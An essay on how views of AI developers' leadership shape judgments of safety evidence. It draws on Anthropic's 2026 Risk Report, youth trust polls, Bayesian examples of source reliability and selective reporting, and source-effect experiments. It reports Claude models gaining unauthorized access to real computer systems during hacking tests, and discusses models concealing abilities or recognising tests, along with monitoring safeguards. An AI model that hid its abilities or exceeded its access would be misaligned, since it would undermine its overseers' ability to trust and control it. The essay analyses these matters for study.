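# How views of a developer's leadership shape judgments of its safety evidence

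## Safety evidence, its judges and the reputation of leaders

Companies that develop advanced AI systems publish claims about how dangerous those systems are and support the claims with safety evidence (tests, data and arguments). Outsiders can check only part of this evidence, so many rely on their existing opinions of the company's leaders. They may accept a weak case because they admire a chief executive, or reject a strong one because they dislike the person presenting it.

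Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its 186-page *Risk Report* on August 14, 2026. A risk report is a developer's published argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February.

Suppose two people read that rating. One thinks Anthropic's leaders are candid and believes the rating, because she thinks a company that wanted to mislead would not have changed it from "very low" to "low". The other thinks the leaders are salespeople and does not believe the rating, seeing the change as a small admission that makes a large reassurance more convincing. Neither has found a flaw in the tests or the argument. Their opinions of Anthropic's leaders have determined what they believe about its models.

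Real readers do something similar, though few admit it as openly as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he called the company's report a moderately positive update, on the presumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". That presumption is about the company's honesty, which the report itself could not confirm.

### What the evidence consists of

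Test results are the most familiar kind of safety evidence. Developers give a model tasks and record what it does, such as whether it can carry out research unaided or whether it hides an ability. Tests become less useful as models improve. A security specialist's next-day commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models now score so close to the top on these tests that the results no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

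Developers usually publish a score and a description of the test, but they mostly keep the full log of what the model did inside the company. Sometimes they don't release the model either. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its Mythos line. Readers of the risk report had no access to that model, so they could not rerun the tests on it.

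Incident records cover what models did when something went wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's account of four break-ins, also describes how the company found them. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests that an outside partner had built. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or logs of a model's words and actions. That search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident only after they began assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other case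 as serious.

An outsider can follow that account but can't repeat any of its steps. Anthropic holds the transcripts, and one of its own models did much of the searching. Occasionally, evidence comes from outside the company. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged a further incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

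Someone has to argue from scores and incidents to a risk level, and that argument is a third kind of evidence. In the misalignment section of the August report, Anthropic made eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. The second is that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low. The third is that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. Later claims concern safeguards, such as monitoring, that might stop a misaligned model from doing catastrophic harm.

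In those later claims, Anthropic judged that safeguards were "likely" to prevent catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from the unknown, pervasive kind. Much of the overall rating therefore depends on the third claim, which Anthropic supports with its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

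Anyone with the public version can check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but checking whether the claims are true is harder because several depend on training details and monitoring records that stay private. Some text is also missing. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". An internal "Stress-Testing Team" could read the full text of an April 2026 risk report, but Anthropic cut passages from the public version, saying that some would help people misuse its models and others would expose commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Both reasons are respectable, but a company hiding bad results could give them too, and a reader of the public version could not tell the difference.

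### Who judges it

Three groups of people pass judgment on this material for everyone else, and they work under very different conditions.

Experts decide whether the evidence supports the claim, but their time and access vary widely. The security specialist posted a reading of the public version within a day. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) took until October 20 and used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed on November 5. The developer controls much of this access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its own set of safety rules, has sections on selecting outside reviewers and on their timing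 and access. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body it set up, has had the power to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

Journalists decide which finding leads the story and what most people will hear about it. They have hours to work from the public document and whatever the company's staff will tell them. Axios published on the day of the report. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), a one-minute brief that its staff wrote from another outlet's story, appeared three days later. The brief describes "Threat Model 1" as covering catastrophes such as biological weapons and "Threat Model 2" as covering smaller hazards, and reports that the rating rose for the second. But Anthropic's own contents list gives misalignment in high-stakes settings as the first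 threat model. Such errors happen when two newsrooms in turn summarize a 186-page argument over a weekend.

Speed also affects what gets noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that most coverage led with the misalignment rating. It suggested that the most serious item was further back, in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's filters are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build such a weapon, but for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, they did not cover a large body of contractors' conversations.

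Regulators decide whether a developer has met its legal duties, and whether to investigate, penalise or restrict it. Their decisions are binding, unlike an expert's review or a headline. They may have months or years to decide, and where the law allows it, they can demand documents that a company would rather keep private. Otherwise, they read the same public version as everyone else. The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator, but it runs its own tests, so it can answer some questions without relying on a developer's word.

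### Claims of safety and claims of danger

Distrust is the cautious attitude only towards claims of safety, where a sceptic who turns out to be wrong has merely worried too much. But developers also publish claims of danger. The August report did both, claiming safety by calling the risk "low" and danger by calling it "higher than in February". Axios put the rising risk in its headline and reported in the story that Anthropic still considered the risk low.

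A reader who distrusts Anthropic's leaders can dismiss a reassuring safety report as self-serving and an alarming one as advertising for a powerful product. People disagree about whether company warnings are a form of marketing. Either dismissal could be correct in a particular case, but if a reader habitually makes both, no report Anthropic could write would change that reader's mind.

Dismissing a true warning and believing a false reassurance both leave a dangerous system in use. Believing a false warning and rejecting a true reassurance both lead to unnecessary restrictions. Blanket distrust guards against false warnings and false reassurances, but it also leads people to reject true ones, so it can still result in either outcome.

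### Reputation, source effect and halo effect

Leadership reputation is what a judge believes about the honesty, competence and motives of the people who run a developer. One event can improve a judge's view of one of these qualities and worsen their view of another, which a single score for trustworthiness can't show. For example, leaving the filters off for eleven months counts against Anthropic's competence, but publishing the fact counts in favour of its honesty. Mowshowitz reacted in roughly this way. He expected mistakes at least as bad and was surprised that the company had chosen to reveal them all.

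A source effect is the change in a judgment when the same material appears under a different name. For example, if one group of readers sees a report under one developer's name and puts the chance of serious harm at 2 percent, and a comparable group sees the same report under another developer's name and puts it at 8 percent, the source effect is six percentage points.

The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression, good or bad, influence judgments of separate particulars. A reader who admires a chief executive's speeches about AI risk may therefore assume that the company's monitoring software works, even though the speeches have no bearing on whether it does. Similarly, a reader who dislikes an executive's politics may doubt a test score for that reason.

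A halo effect can produce a source effect, but so can other things, some of them sensible. For example, a reader who knows that a developer withheld bad results in the past may expect stronger evidence from its next report than from a rival's. Researchers cannot tell from the size of a source effect alone what caused it.

A verdict tracks the evidence if it changes when the evidence changes and stays the same when only the name on the report changes. Both conditions are needed, because someone who answers "low" to every report, whoever wrote it, shows no source effect but is not judging the evidence either. The second condition holds without qualification only if the reader can see everything that matters. When passages are missing and transcripts are private, the name may carry some information about what is missing, and a careful reader could give it some weight. Anthropic's leaders do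 not ask for more than that, at least on paper. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, wrote in the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith".

### How far the public trusts AI leaders

In August 2026, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab released a survey of Americans aged 18 to 34. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* (2026) gives the sample size as 1,088. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Respondents considered nine executives. The "trust" shares below come from the technology site TechSpot, and the "don't trust" shares from Wilkins and TechRadar.

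| Leader | Company | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | 71% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | no figure reported | about 70% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% | 75% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | 75% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% | 81% |

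For a simple random sample of this size the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. A bigger problem is that the two shares add up to 100, within a point of rounding, for nearly every leader, which leaves no room for respondents who had never heard of the person. Some 20-year-olds surely could not place Alex Karp or Dario Amodei, yet none of these press accounts explains how the pollsters counted them. The pollsters may have dropped them from the percentages. Or respondents may have had to choose one of the two answers, in which case part of the "don't trust" column reflects unfamiliarity, and less famous leaders would look worse than they deserve.

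An "unsure" option can make a large difference. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, asked 541 registered voters in its *TOP National CEO Poll June 2025* (2025) whom they trusted most to make decisions about technology policy, including AI. Big tech executives were the choice of 7 percent, against 24 percent for the federal government and 28 percent for state governments. The largest group, 41 percent, chose "not sure". The question and sample differ from CNBC's, so these figures do not correct CNBC's, but they suggest that many people have no settled view until a pollster requires one.

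The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that Amodei has called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and traced it to decades of scepticism toward big institutions. The table fits that reading fairly well. Where trust figures exist, they fall between 19 and 35 percent for nine people with very different records, which looks more like a general attitude to technology bosses than nine separate assessments. Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University likewise found that most Americans have little or no trust in how businesses use AI, and that trust in businesses to use it responsibly had declined.

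All these polls measure trust in people or companies, not how anyone reads evidence. The CNBC respondents saw no test results or risk report. CNBC published its findings on August 13, the day before Anthropic released its risk report, so their answers cannot be a reaction to it. They were also not a sample of experts, journalists or regulators.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. They also cited earlier work in which people who trusted an industry tended to judge information about its companies favourably. But a survey of this kind measures trust and opinion at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Some respondents may have judged the risks in light of an existing distrust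 of the companies, while others may have lost trust after considering the risks.

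## How much the source of a claim should count

People often disagree about whether the character of an AI company's leaders should affect how we judge its safety evidence. Some think it is a basic mistake to judge evidence by who presents it. Others think that a report outsiders cannot check is only as reliable as the people who wrote it. Each view is right in some cases, and we can tell which by using an idea from probability theory called screening off.

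### The case for ignoring the source

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of its source. A related error, the ad hominem argument, attacks the person making a claim instead of the claim itself. A valid mathematical proof is still valid if a chief executive who has lied about revenue presents it, and anyone able to follow the proof can confirm that without knowing whose it is.

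*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay by a writer on rationality and AI risk, gives a well-known modern version of the case. In it, a listener named Arthur hears two surprising claims about rocks, one from Barry, a famous geologist, and the other from Charles, a teenager with a long arrest record. Neither gives a reason, and Arthur sensibly believes Barry. Arthur then hears two surprising claims about physics. David supports his with a detailed argument and references, while Ernie's argument has large gaps, so Arthur believes David.

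If Barry and Charles then give Arthur full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, Barry's advantage almost disappears. If Arthur also learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials, David keeps nearly all of his advantage. A good enough argument can make credentials almost irrelevant, but a known argument still matters whatever the credentials of the person making it.

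Yudkowsky said this holds only if Arthur can follow the arguments and the speakers have given all of their reasons. Even then, authority counts for something, because a real expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that nobody has mentioned, and may judge a step in the argument by intuitions that took thirty years to form. Yudkowsky would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he had also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and on that point he trusted the algebra over Jaynes's reputation.

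Commenting on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely give full technical cases to audiences able to understand them, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually defer too much to authority when they could partly check an argument. Seventeen years later, another commenter described the opposite problem, saying that popular cranks often win debates against experts because listeners overrate their own understanding, and that a partial check can easily miss the one flaw that ruins an argument. Some readers of a long risk report will defer to it without checking what they could, and others will check a few pages and think they have checked the whole report.

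### The case for using it

Most of what anyone knows came from other people, and philosophers have long argued about what makes it reasonable to believe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two camps. Reductionists think trust in testimony needs support from perception, memory and ordinary inference, such as the observation that a speaker is usually right. Anti-reductionists think testimony is itself a reason for belief. Tyler Burge, for example, holds that people are entitled to accept what others present as true unless they have stronger reasons not to.

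We can see that facts about a speaker matter without settling that dispute. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the example of someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a voice nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, even though the descriptions themselves haven't changed.

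Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the most useful, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may become easy for anyone to check later. Few people can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one.

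On interests, Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may fund the more promising drugs. Still, a reader who has only a study's conclusion would be unwise to ignore who paid for it.

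In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, the psychologists Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) give a mathematical account in which considering the source is part of weighing evidence correctly. They start from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless, and higher ratios support the claim more strongly. When the evidence is a report from a source that may be unreliable, the probability of the report is an average of its probability if the source is reliable and its probability if the source isn't, weighted by how likely each case is. Calculating this average once for a true claim and once for a false one, then dividing the first by the second, gives another likelihood ratio.

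### Screening off

Evidence screens off its source when, once it is fully known, who presented it tells you nothing more about the claim. Yudkowsky explained the idea with a sprinkler. Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and when it is on there is a 90 percent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 percent, and learning that it is also night should change nothing:

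P(slippery | sprinkler, night) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

The reputation of a developer's leaders is a clue about whether the company ran its safety tests properly and reported them fully. A reader who can see for certain that it did both no longer needs to consider their reputation.

This largely settles the dispute, because the two sides were describing different situations. Barry's bare assertion about rocks is like the voice by the parked car, since in both cases the listener has no evidence except the speaker. A complete technical case is like the proof, which anyone competent can check. The source of a claim matters only to the extent that evidence is missing, whether because the reader can't follow some of the steps or because the author left out counterevidence or kept data private.

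Two people can therefore properly give different weight to the same source. METR, which saw some of Anthropic's non-public data, has less need to rely on an opinion of the company's leaders than a journalist who has seen only the public version. The source should also count for less as evidence arrives. If a sceptic demands the full test logs, finds nothing wrong in them and remains just as sceptical, the missing logs were not the reason for the scepticism.

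### A worked example

Suppose a reader initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A careful developer runs a test that a safe model passes with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.2 = 4.75. A careless developer reports a pass regardless of the result.

The set-up adapts a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a source in that model as either perfectly reliable or a "randomizer", whose reports have no connection with the truth. In the version used here, the reliable source has an imperfect test, and the unreliable one always gives the same answer.

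The developer reports a pass. One reader is 90 percent sure that the developer is careful, and calculates as follows:

- Chance of this report if the model is safe: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955
- Chance of this report if it is unsafe: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28
- Likelihood ratio: 0.955 ÷ 0.28 = 3.41

Because the reader started at even odds, the probability that the model is safe is now 3.41 ÷ 4.41, or 0.77. A second reader, who is only 40 percent sure that the developer is careful, gets 0.98 and 0.68 from the same sums. The ratio is then 1.44, and the probability is 0.59.

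| Who ran the test | Reader's trust in the developer | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 90% | 3.41 | 0.77 |
| Developer | 40% | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| Trusted outsider | 90% or 40% | 4.75 | 0.83 |

The first two readers' estimates differ by 18 percentage points, but neither reader has made a mistake, and each conclusion is as reasonable as the opinion of the developer behind it. If an outsider whom both trust runs the test and the model passes, both reach 0.83. They still disagree about the developer's leaders, but this no longer affects what they believe about the model. The distrustful reader's estimate changes much more than the trusting reader's, so a careful developer with a bad reputation has the most to gain from letting a trusted outsider run the test.

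A better test would not help that developer nearly as much. Hahn and colleagues pointed out that a partly reliable source can change belief only by a limited amount, however strong the evidence it reports. Suppose the test were perfect, so that safe models always passed and unsafe ones never did. The distrustful reader would still see a 60 percent chance that the developer would report a pass even if the model had failed. The likelihood ratio would then be at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, and the probability of safety at most 0.63. For the trusting reader, the probability of safety would be at most 0.91.

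More tests would not help much either. If the developer reports passes on three independent runs of the original test, the distrustful reader's ratio rises only from 1.44 to 1.56. Ten passes out of ten lower it to 1.40, slightly below the ratio for a single pass. A careful developer with a safe model would have a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in ten runs, so a perfect record gives the reader more reason to suspect carelessness.

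Merdes and colleagues found that when a reader considers all of a source's reports together, the reader's initial opinion of the source never "washes out", however many reports arrive. They also simulated readers who received ten reports and adjusted their trust in the source according to how well each report fitted what they already believed. When these readers started without special knowledge of the subject, they were hardly more accurate than readers who never adjusted their trust. A source's reliability is much easier to learn from known outcomes. People can judge a pregnancy test, for example, because they eventually find out who was pregnant. This is a good reason to prefer Goldman's track records to impressions formed while reading the report.

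### Selective reporting

A developer can run every test carefully, report nothing false, and still mislead through selective reporting, which means publishing only the results that favour a conclusion. Suppose a developer runs the same test five times, with independent results, and publishes only the best one. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once. An unsafe model that fails each run with probability 0.8 fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it passes at least once with probability 0.67. The likelihood ratio of the published pass is therefore about 1 ÷ 0.67, or 1.49, compared with 4.75 for a single planned run.

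That leaves the probability of safety at 0.60, almost exactly the distrustful reader's estimate. Leaving out four results weakens the evidence about as much as a 60 percent chance that the developer would have reported a pass regardless.

The missing results might have settled the question. If the model passed all five runs, the full record has a likelihood ratio of about 2,400 to 1 in favour of safety. If it passed only one, the ratio is about 14,000 to 1 against. A developer could truthfully report that "the model passed" in either case. Real test runs are rarely independent, because a flaw in the test affects every run, so real records are less decisive than in this example. But they are still far more informative than one chosen result.

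A team can select favorable results without intending to deceive. It may treat each failure as a sign that the test is broken, fix the test, and stop once the model passes.

Critics can also publish results selectively. In this example, a dangerous model is 16 times as likely as a safe one to fail a single planned run (0.8 ÷ 0.05), so a failure is strong evidence of danger. If a critic runs the test twenty times and publishes one failure, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because a safe model would fail at least once in twenty runs with probability 0.64. Readers therefore can't infer much from an alarming transcript until they know how many others the critic discarded.

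### Silence as evidence

If developers tend to publish good results and withhold bad ones, a missing result is itself evidence. Grossman (1981) took this reasoning to its limit in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using the example of a seller whose boxes hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may not lie about the number but may say as little as he likes. If he labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so it pays him to state the true number.

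Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for what he called games of persuasion, in which an interested party chooses which data to show a decision-maker. His examples were a salesman facing a customer and a regulated firm facing a regulator. The decision-maker's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The interested party's best reply is to disclose everything.

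These results depend on several conditions:

- The seller cannot get away with lying, because others can cheaply check what he discloses.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- The audience knows that the seller has the information.
- The audience can tell when he has withheld something.

Grossman's own examples show how easily the conditions can fail. A doctor can disclose his medical school and the malpractice suits against him with little effort. But to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers, he might have to give the patient four years of medical training, and if he just calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, nobody can check the claim.

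For AI developers, each condition holds only in part. Disclosure has security and commercial drawbacks, which Anthropic cited as reasons for its redactions. Readers can see marked redactions, but they can't tell when a report leaves out a test they have never heard of. They also may not know whether the developer ran a particular test.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that the developer publishes every pass and hides every failure, and that readers know it ran the test. If it publishes nothing, the model must have failed, and the probability of safety falls from 0.5 to 0.06. If readers think there was only an even chance that the developer ran the test, silence lowers the probability to 0.37. The result is the same if they know it ran the test but think it would have kept half of its passes private for security reasons. In both cases, silence is still evidence against safety, but it no longer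 shows that the model failed.

Readers need to ask what a particular source would have said if the news were good. Hahn and colleagues described related work on references for university applicants. A letter that says only that James is punctual and polite can lower a reader's opinion of him, because a referee who knew he was brilliant would have mentioned it. The same letter should not lower the reader's opinion if the referee had no way of knowing. Similarly, if a developer reports a test for four models in a row and omits it for the fifth, readers have good reason to ask why. They may find an innocent explanation, such as the test having become saturated.

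### Three proper uses of reputation

Leadership reputation can properly stand in for missing evidence in three places.

The source of a claim most obviously matters when readers cannot see the data behind it, such as the transcripts that Anthropic searched for incidents. How far to trust the company's account of that search depends on whether the people responsible were competent enough to search well and honest enough to report what they found. The figures 3.41 and 1.44 measure this kind of trust.

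A developer's reputation also affects how readers judge its choice of what to publish. A reader who sees one pass, and doesn't know whether it was the only run or the best of five, has to estimate how likely each is. If the two are equally likely, the likelihood ratio is about 2.2, compared with 4.75 for a single run and 1.49 for the best of five. Honesty matters more than competence here, because a very capable team is also good at finding the result it wants. Mowshowitz's presumption about Anthropic's omissions was a judgment of this kind.

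The remaining case is a promise about future conduct, such as to keep monitoring a model after release or to stop training if a test shows a certain danger. Disclosure can't verify conduct that hasn't happened yet, so readers can only consider the leaders' motives, their record of keeping similar promises, and what would happen to them if they broke this one. In Grossman's analysis of warranties, buyers can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, and a guarantee against breakdowns costs the maker of a bad car more than the maker of a good one. Similarly, readers need less faith in a developer's leaders when breaking a promise would have serious consequences for them. Leaders also leave, and a successor may not feel bound by the promise.

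None of these uses applies to evidence that a reader can check directly. If a published argument has a gap, the gap is there no matter who wrote the argument.

### Counting the same distrust several times

The most serious error is to count one opinion of a developer's leaders several times in the same judgment. The reader who is 40 percent sure that the developer is careful should end at 0.59. But she might start by lowering her initial probability from 0.5 to 0.3, because she wouldn't expect such people to build a safe model. She might then discount the reported pass to a ratio of 1.44, because she doesn't trust them to report honestly, which brings her to 0.38. If she finally takes a third off as a precaution, she ends at about 0.25, thinking she has three separate reasons for doubt when all three come from her opinion of the leaders.

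Admirers can do the same thing in reverse. The reader who is 90 percent sure the developer is careful should end at 0.77, but if he first raises his starting probability to 0.7 because he likes the chief executive, he ends at 0.89.

Lowering the starting probability is sometimes justified. Merdes and colleagues assume that a source's reliability is unrelated to whether the claim is true, which is reasonable when the claim is about vaccines and the source is an acquaintance on social media. It is less reasonable when a company reports on its own product, because a company that tests carelessly may well build carelessly too. But a reader who thinks so needs evidence about how the company builds models, such as a record of ignoring its engineers' warnings. General dislike of the company is not such evidence, and the reader has already counted it by giving the test result less weight.

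A less obvious form of double counting happens when a reader rereads the same report. In the example, a reported pass should lower the distrustful reader's confidence that the developer is careful from 40 to 28 percent, because careless developers report passes more often than careful ones. But if she starts again from 0.5 and rereads the report with this lower trust, she gets 0.56 instead of 0.59. Another round gives 0.54. If she continues, the report will eventually have no effect on her estimate, though she has learned nothing new. Merdes and colleagues found a related problem in readers who update their trust after each report and carry the new figure forward to the next. Such readers give some evidence too much weight and some too little, and the order in which the reports arrive affects their conclusions.

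Distrust can also grow as people repeat one another's claims. Goldman considered a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If they are as likely to agree with him when he is wrong as when he is right, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. Ten articles that criticise a chief executive may likewise rest on one former employee's account. Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, a follower who chose carefully whom to follow may provide some evidence that the choice was a good one. Even so, a reader who sees the same accusation in ten places should find out how many people made it independently before counting it as ten.

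Once a trusted outsider has run a safety test and seen the model pass, the developer's reputation for honest reporting should no longer affect how much weight the result gets. A reader who still wants to discount the result must be able to say how the developer could have influenced it, perhaps by supplying a different model from the one it released or by choosing which tests the outsider ran.

### Claims against interest

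A claim against interest is a statement that goes against the interests of the person who makes it, and is more credible for that reason. Goldman defended the converse, that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person is less credible. The example shows why a claim against interest should gain credibility. A careless developer always reports a pass, so a developer that reports a failure must be careful. Its report therefore carries the full weight of the test, a ratio of 16 to 1 in favour of danger. Both readers end at a 0.06 probability of safety, whether they began by trusting the developer 90 percent or 40 percent. Even the distrustful reader has no reason to discount the report, because that reader believes a careless developer would not have made it.

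This depends on the claim really being against the developer's interest. AI companies sell capability, and calling a model dangerous often implies that it is powerful. Such a warning may attract investors and customers, or encourage regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Suppose a careless developer would report an alarming result half the time, whatever the truth, because alarm is good publicity. The two readers' estimates then differ again after an alarming report, with the trusting reader putting the probability of safety at 0.11 and the distrustful one at 0.34. The warning is still evidence of danger for both of them, but it no longer has the extra credibility of a claim against interest.

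Whether an admission goes against a company's interest depends on how much it harms the company and how much it helps. Anthropic's disclosure of the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters is a fairly good example, because it made the company look careless and did little to advertise its models. Raising a risk rating from "very low" to "low" is a weaker one, because the change may embarrass the company but also suggests that its models have become more capable. A company that keeps a finished model off the market loses revenue, which makes the accompanying warning more believable, provided that it could otherwise have sold the model. If the model was too expensive to run or wasn't ready, the company gave up very little.

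The same questions apply to everyone else who comments on AI risk. We would expect a campaigner to warn of disaster and an investor to call the danger exaggerated. Goldman noted that whole research communities may exaggerate the strength of their findings to attract funding, and people who study AI risks could do this as easily as people who build AI systems. When a critic concedes that a test by a company they dislike was sound, that claim also goes against the critic's interest, so it deserves the same extra credit as a company's admission that its own model failed.

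## What experiments show about names and judgment

Psychologists were running experiments on source effects by the 1950s, and later researchers have run similar experiments with journal reviewers, doctors and auditors. The name attached to the material often changes how people judge it, sometimes greatly. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the judges could have learned from the name that they could not learn from the material.

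### Credibility, liking and rivalry

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had more than 200 Yale students read short articles on four current questions, including whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party newspaper. Across the four topics, the net share of readers who moved towards the article's conclusion was 23 percent when the source was credible and about 7 percent when it was not. Readers learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source.

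Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The net shift had fallen to about 12 percent for the credible sources and risen to about 14 percent for the others. The students seemed to remember the content but no longer connected it with its source. In 1953, Kelman and Hovland found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back.

The students could not check the physics, so trusting Oppenheimer more than *Pravda* was reasonable. The fading of the source's influence over the next month is harder to defend, since *Pravda* had not become more reliable. Someone who rightly discounts a company's unsupported claim may likewise half believe it a month later.

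In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students at the University of Michigan one of two filmed interviews with a college instructor who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the films, but his face and accent did not. The students could see and hear everything they needed to judge his face and accent, so their different judgments of them were an error.

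The students also denied that their liking for the instructor had affected these ratings. Some who saw the cold version believed instead that his accent and manner had made them dislike him. So a judge's sincere assurance that a leader's reputation played no part is weak evidence that it didn't.

Rivalry can have a similar effect. *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (Ross and Stillinger, 1991) describes a Cold War survey in which American pedestrians considered a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When told that President Reagan had proposed it, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80 percent when the plan was attributed to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when it was attributed to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

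Some of that drop is reasonable. A rival presumably likes the terms he offers, and a pedestrian can't tell what a missile treaty leaves out. But the psychologists saw a similar pattern among Stanford students who were pressing the university to sell its investments in companies doing business in South Africa. The students thought less of a compromise once they believed the university was about to adopt it. They knew the university and the issue well, so hidden terms are a less convincing explanation. Ross and Stillinger called this reactive devaluation, valuing a proposal less because an opponent has offered it.

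### One finance paper under three names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) is the most informative experiment on professionals. It used a single finance manuscript by two economists at Chapman University. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

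The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper after receiving an invitation that named no author. They were then sent a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision | Agreed that the data supported the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% | 21% |
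| None | 110 | 48% | 24% | 36% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% | 58% |

Reviewers were more likely to say that the data supported the conclusions when Smith's name was on the paper, and they also rated its figures and tables higher. A reviewer can defend giving a laureate some extra credit, since reviewers rarely repeat every calculation and an economist with a long record may be less likely to have made a mistake that they would miss. But here the name also changed their answers about contents they could read for themselves. Huber and colleagues compared this influence to the halo effect and thought personal loyalty was unlikely, since few of the reviewers would have known Smith and the reports were anonymous.

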